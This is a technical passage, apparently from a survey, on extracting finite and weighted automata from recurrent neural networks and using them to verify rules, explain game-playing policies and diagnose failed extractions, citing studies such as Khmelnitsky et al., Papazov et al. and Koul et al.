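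A good intervention also changes the part of the hidden state that supposedly doesn't matter. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) does this for networks that choose actions. The networks typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution from scratch, compared with 50 when they started from a hidden state that already encoded it. Randomising all but a selected set of dimensions left the time at 50 steps, while randomising only the selected dimensions brought it back to 250.

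Interventions can also reveal that a network works very differently from the machine whose outputs it reproduces. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained Elman networks with ReLU units to imitate hidden Markov models with two to five states, giving the networks random noise as input at every step. Without noise, every network settled at a single point, rather than having a separate resting point for each state of the model. With noise, the network's hidden state moved around closed loops, slowing down in regions where one output was likely. For models whose states form a chain, adding states did not add slow regions.

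In the network trained on a two-state model, six units controlled the switching between slow regions, three for each direction. Silencing them trapped the hidden state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Similar changes to other units didn't disrupt the switching. This doesn't contradict Casey's theorem, which concerns noise that the network has to resist, because the noise here drives the changes of state.

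Torre and colleagues compared outputs using summary statistics, such as how often each output occurred and how often one followed another. Two sources can agree on these statistics and still give different probabilities to longer strings, so a stricter test of the outputs might also reveal some of the difference in mechanism.

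## What does a positive or a negative finding tell us about the model?

If a small automaton agrees with a trained network, we can use the automaton to answer questions that are hard to answer from the network's weights, such as whether the network ever accepts a forbidden string. How well the answers apply to the network depends on how closely the two agree. If we find no small automaton, the network may have learned a rule that needs unlimited memory, but the training or the extraction may also have failed.

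### Checking for forbidden behaviour

Suppose a network classifies sequences of cruise-control actions as normal or abnormal. It should never accept a sequence in which the driver brakes twice without accelerating in between. A small automaton can recognise the sequences that break this rule. To check an automaton extracted from the network, a program runs it alongside the rule-breaking automaton and looks for a reachable pair of states in which both accept. The 7,708-state automaton from the TAYSIR competition and a four-state automaton for the rule have only 30,832 pairs of states, which a computer can check quickly.

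A result from checking an extracted automaton may not hold for the network. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on a cruise-control task to 99.91% accuracy. Five of the automata they extracted accepted forbidden sequences, but the network rejected every such sequence that the check produced. Tests on two million further sequences per automaton also found no violation by the network.

Their own method avoids these false alarms because it learns an automaton only for the network's violations. They tried it on an LSTM that classified logs from Hadoop, a distributed file system, as normal or anomalous. Logs contain 29 types of message, 13 of which never occurred in the normal logs used for training. The LSTM hadn't accepted any anomalous logs in a test set of 33,600, yet the method found logs that it accepted as normal even though they contained one of the 13 types. On another network, which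 recognised a pattern in DNA, extracting a full automaton always ran out of time, but their method finished and found no violation.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check each automaton that L* produces against the rule. If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, they run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, they have found a real violation. Otherwise, L* can use the string as a counterexample to improve the automaton. Once the automaton satisfies the rule, they test whether the network accepts any strings that the automaton rejects.

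They compared this method with two simpler ones on 30 LSTMs trained on random regular languages, using 138 rules that a perfectly trained network would obey:

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Alternating | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

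Random testing found the most violations, but they were about ten times as long as those from the alternating method and so harder to interpret. The alternating method's final automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319 when extraction came first. An automaton can therefore help find errors in a network long before it describes the network well.

The automaton can also show that an error belongs to a pattern. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and the automaton extracted from it had a loop labelled abce. The network accepted every string made of 1 to 100 repetitions of abce followed by e, all of which the rule forbids. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such patterns for 81 of the 109 violations.

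They also trained seven LSTMs to recognise possible chains of contact between people, as in contact tracing. Average test accuracy was 99%, but every network accepted at least one chain of two people who had never met. The valid chains in training had 5 to 15 people, and the test data did not cover chains as short as two.

Any violation the alternating method finds is real, because the network has accepted the string. Finding none is less conclusive, since with the settings used on the random languages it shows only, with 99.95% confidence, that violations have a probability below 0.05% under the chosen distribution.

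To prove that a rule holds on every string, we need an argument about the network itself. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants to turn questions about recurrent networks into simpler ones about non-recurrent networks. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every update. In the letter counter, for example, the first unit is always 1 and the second is never negative, so the network never outputs a negative number, even though no finite automaton computes its count. The proof that sigmoid networks can follow an automaton forever also uses an invariant, namely that high units stay high and low units stay low. But failing to find an invariant doesn't show that the network breaks the rule.

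### Which conclusions survive a small error?

If an automaton and a network disagree on 1% of strings from some distribution, their acceptance rates and accuracies on that distribution differ by at most one percentage point. An automaton with a small error can therefore still support conclusions about the network's averages on that distribution.

High agreement between the network and the automaton doesn't show that the network never accepts a forbidden string. If forbidden strings make up 0.5% of the distribution, the two could agree on 99.5% of strings even if the network accepts every forbidden string and the automaton rejects them all. Someone who chooses the inputs deliberately could then trigger the error every time. A single run can confirm that the network accepts at least one forbidden string.

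Small errors also matter more when a network's outputs affect its later inputs. If a controller has a 0.1% chance of choosing a wrong action at each step, the chance of at least one wrong action in 1,000 steps is 63%, and a single wrong action can change all the inputs that follow.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) follows a language model's possible continuations, drops the unlikely ones and checks the resulting probabilistic machine, with a proved bound on the error this introduces. If the dropped continuations have a total probability of 1%, for example, forbidden outputs can be at most one percentage point more likely in the model than in the machine. This is useful for estimating risk, but it cannot prove that the model will never produce a forbidden output.

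*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) rewrites a restricted kind of transformer as a recurrent network, extracts a weighted automaton by spectral learning, and then uses a statistical test to check whether the two give the same distribution over strings. It uses the automaton to reason about the model only if they pass. Such tests can normally detect only differences above a chosen size, so passing supports claims about typical behaviour better than claims about rare strings.

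### Proving that an extracted automaton follows the intended rule

The strongest positive results come from tasks with a known algorithm. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to do arithmetic on an unlimited grid. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. Most of the networks are second-order and linear, except for a final step that picks the highest-scoring action. The networks learned from records of a correct program's actions, without its internal states.

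Some networks trained on 25 records of binary addition, with numbers of up to three digits, could add 5,000-digit numbers correctly. The longest additions took about 50 million steps, and the networks chose the right action at every step.

Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite automata. One of their methods links hidden states that are within a certain distance of each other, then merges the linked groups until each symbol leads from each group to only one group. If this produces a contradiction, the method halves the distance and starts again. They proved that eight extracted automata follow the intended algorithms on inputs of every length. The proofs match each automaton state to a phase of the algorithm and show by induction that this match holds at every step. Some of these automata can simulate any Turing machine that works on binary inputs, given a description of it on the grid.

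Testing alone could not have established this. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state automaton that matches the correct 11-state program on all additions of numbers with up to three digits, but stops too early on some longer numbers. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such automata, how long the test inputs must be to show that the two always agree. The unlimited grid causes this difficulty, since a finite check is enough for ordinary finite automata.

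The proofs cover the automata. Extending them to the networks requires an assumption, which for the distance-based method is that no further run would change the extracted automaton. In one example, the automaton stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

### When an exact automaton explains little

Large automata are hard for people to understand, even though computers can check them easily. An automaton can also be more complex than its number of states suggests. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted controllers from recurrent networks that had learned to act on incomplete information. Many of these controllers have three memory states, but their actions also depend on the current observation. One task has about 158,000 possible observations, so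 a complete description of a three-state controller for it could need about 474,000 entries.

These controllers are useful even if nobody can read them. Hudák and colleagues can calculate a controller's expected score exactly but can only estimate the network's score from simulations. On the task with 158,000 observations, the networks scored about 0.85, the three-state controllers 0.84, and a leading conventional solver 0.58. Anyone who uses the controller instead of the network doesn't need the two to be equivalent, because the exact score was calculated for the controller.

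Reading individual entries of a weighted automaton's matrices explains very little, because a change of basis can alter almost every entry without affecting the outputs.

Papazov and colleagues reduce this freedom in one version of their networks by requiring the entries in each column of a transition matrix to be probabilities of moving from one state to another, which add up to 1. Further training pushes these probabilities close to 0 or 1, and taking the largest entry in each column gives a finite automaton. But the restriction makes training harder, and these networks could not learn even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

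### Automata from game-playing networks

A small automaton extracted from a recurrent network can easily mislead, as networks that play video games show. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) inserted two bottlenecks into trained GRUs, one for the hidden state and one for the screen image. Each bottleneck's units can only be −1, 0 or 1. They recorded the resulting codes during play, built an automaton from them and minimised it.

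In Pong, the automaton was reduced from 373 states and 372 screen codes to 3 states and 10 codes, and it still got a perfect score. The screen alone determined its next action, so it needed no memory. In Bowling, the automaton followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

The results were worse in other games. In Breakout, the GRU scored 773 but the best automaton scored only 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the automaton never pressed it. The bottlenecks reproduced this rare situation badly, although they reproduced common ones well.

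Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimisation had merged states with very different roles in the game. They went back to the automata before minimisation and looked for branching states, where the next state depends on the screen. They then removed branches one at a time and kept each change if the score stayed about the same. The table also covers two simpler control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander):

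| Task | States | Branching states | Branching states after removal | States after minimisation | Branching states after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 19 |

In all seven Atari games studied, the automaton could ignore the screen without losing points. One choice in Pong depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but this had no effect on the score. These versions of the games are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same screens. A player can therefore rely on the screen or on a memorised sequence of actions, and both are correct descriptions of how Pong is played.

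Boxing is the clearest example of the danger of minimisation. The original automaton never branches, but every state of the minimised one does, probably because most combinations of state and screen code never occurred during play, so the minimisation algorithm could assign them any next state. The Lunar Lander scores support this explanation. Minimisation should preserve behaviour, but the score fell from 204.9 to 147, as expected if the lander reached combinations missing from the record.

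The CartPole automaton was easy to understand once Danesh and colleagues removed branches from it. It mostly pushes the cart left or right, depending on the pole's speed and angle. The Lunar Lander automaton still had 230 branching states, and they could not describe its strategy concisely. When they added randomness to the Atari games, different rounds produced largely separate sets of states. The researchers suggest that the extraction may have failed, or that the networks may really store many separate sequences of actions.

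### Four reasons for a negative result

A network may have learned a rule that no finite automaton can express. In that case, it gets the counterexamples right, as with the early ones for balanced parentheses. This suggests that the network's rule extends beyond the current automaton.

Imperfect learning produces a different kind of counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the intended rule. The LSTM that accepted email addresses without an @ sign is an example. If nobody knows the intended rule, as with most natural language tasks, we can train several networks on the same data and compare them. Accidental errors usually differ between networks, while a shared rule should appear in most of them.

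Sometimes the network follows a simple rule but we have chosen the wrong kind of automaton to describe it, such as a finite automaton for counting letters. In that case, the Hankel rank levels off as the block grows, and a weighted automaton fitted to short strings should also predict the network's outputs on longer ones.

Finally, the search may have stopped too early or used a poor method. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested the same set of LSTMs in three ways. They found 94 violations with random strings, 109 when the current automaton guided the choice of strings, and only 30 when the network's outputs guided it. Someone who had used only the last method could easily have concluded that most of the networks obeyed their rules.

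The four causes can occur together, but each tends to leave different signs:

| Cause | States as strings get longer | Hankel rank as the block grows | Error as the search continues | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule beyond both kinds of automaton | grow steadily | grows steadily | falls, but returns on longer strings | Does the network answer counterexamples correctly? |
| Imperfect learning | grow in irregular jumps | many small singular values | falls slowly | Does the network break the intended rule? |
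| Weighted automaton needed | grow steadily | levels off | falls, but returns on longer strings | Does a weighted automaton predict longer strings? |
| Search stopped too early | level off under a better search | levels off | falls sharply under a better search | Does another method find a smaller automaton? |

Koul and colleagues' results on two Tomita grammars show how to use these signs. They trained a GRU with ten units on each grammar and tried bottlenecks of two sizes:

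| Grammar | States in correct automaton | GRU's accuracy | Units in bottleneck | Accuracy with bottleneck | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 8 | 96% | 115 |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 16 | 100% | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 99% | 8 | 98% | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 99% | 16 | 99% | 11 |

The 115-state automaton for grammar 5 came from a fault in the extraction rather than from anything complicated the GRU had learned, because a larger bottleneck gave the correct four-state automaton from the same GRU. The fault was in the smaller bottleneck, because the GRU had perfect accuracy on its own and lost accuracy as soon as that bottleneck was added, before anyone had built an automaton. Eight units with three values each allow 6,561 codes, far more than the task needs, so the bottleneck probably failed because it reproduced some hidden states inaccurately.

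For grammar 6, doubling the size of the bottleneck hardly changed the number of states, and accuracy stayed close to the GRU's own 99%. This suggests that the GRU learned the grammar imperfectly, but the evidence is weak because it made only one error on the 100 test strings. A better test would use strings on which the 11-state automaton differs from the correct three-state one. If the GRU also gets these strings wrong, the extra states describe its mistakes; otherwise, the extraction introduced the errors.

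Hudák and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task with no known correct automaton. As their network improved, the extracted controller fell further behind it. When they let the controller keep a continuous hidden state and left the rest of the extraction unchanged, it matched the network's performance again, so the limit on memory had caused the gap. They could test separately whether adding states to a finite controller could also close the gap.
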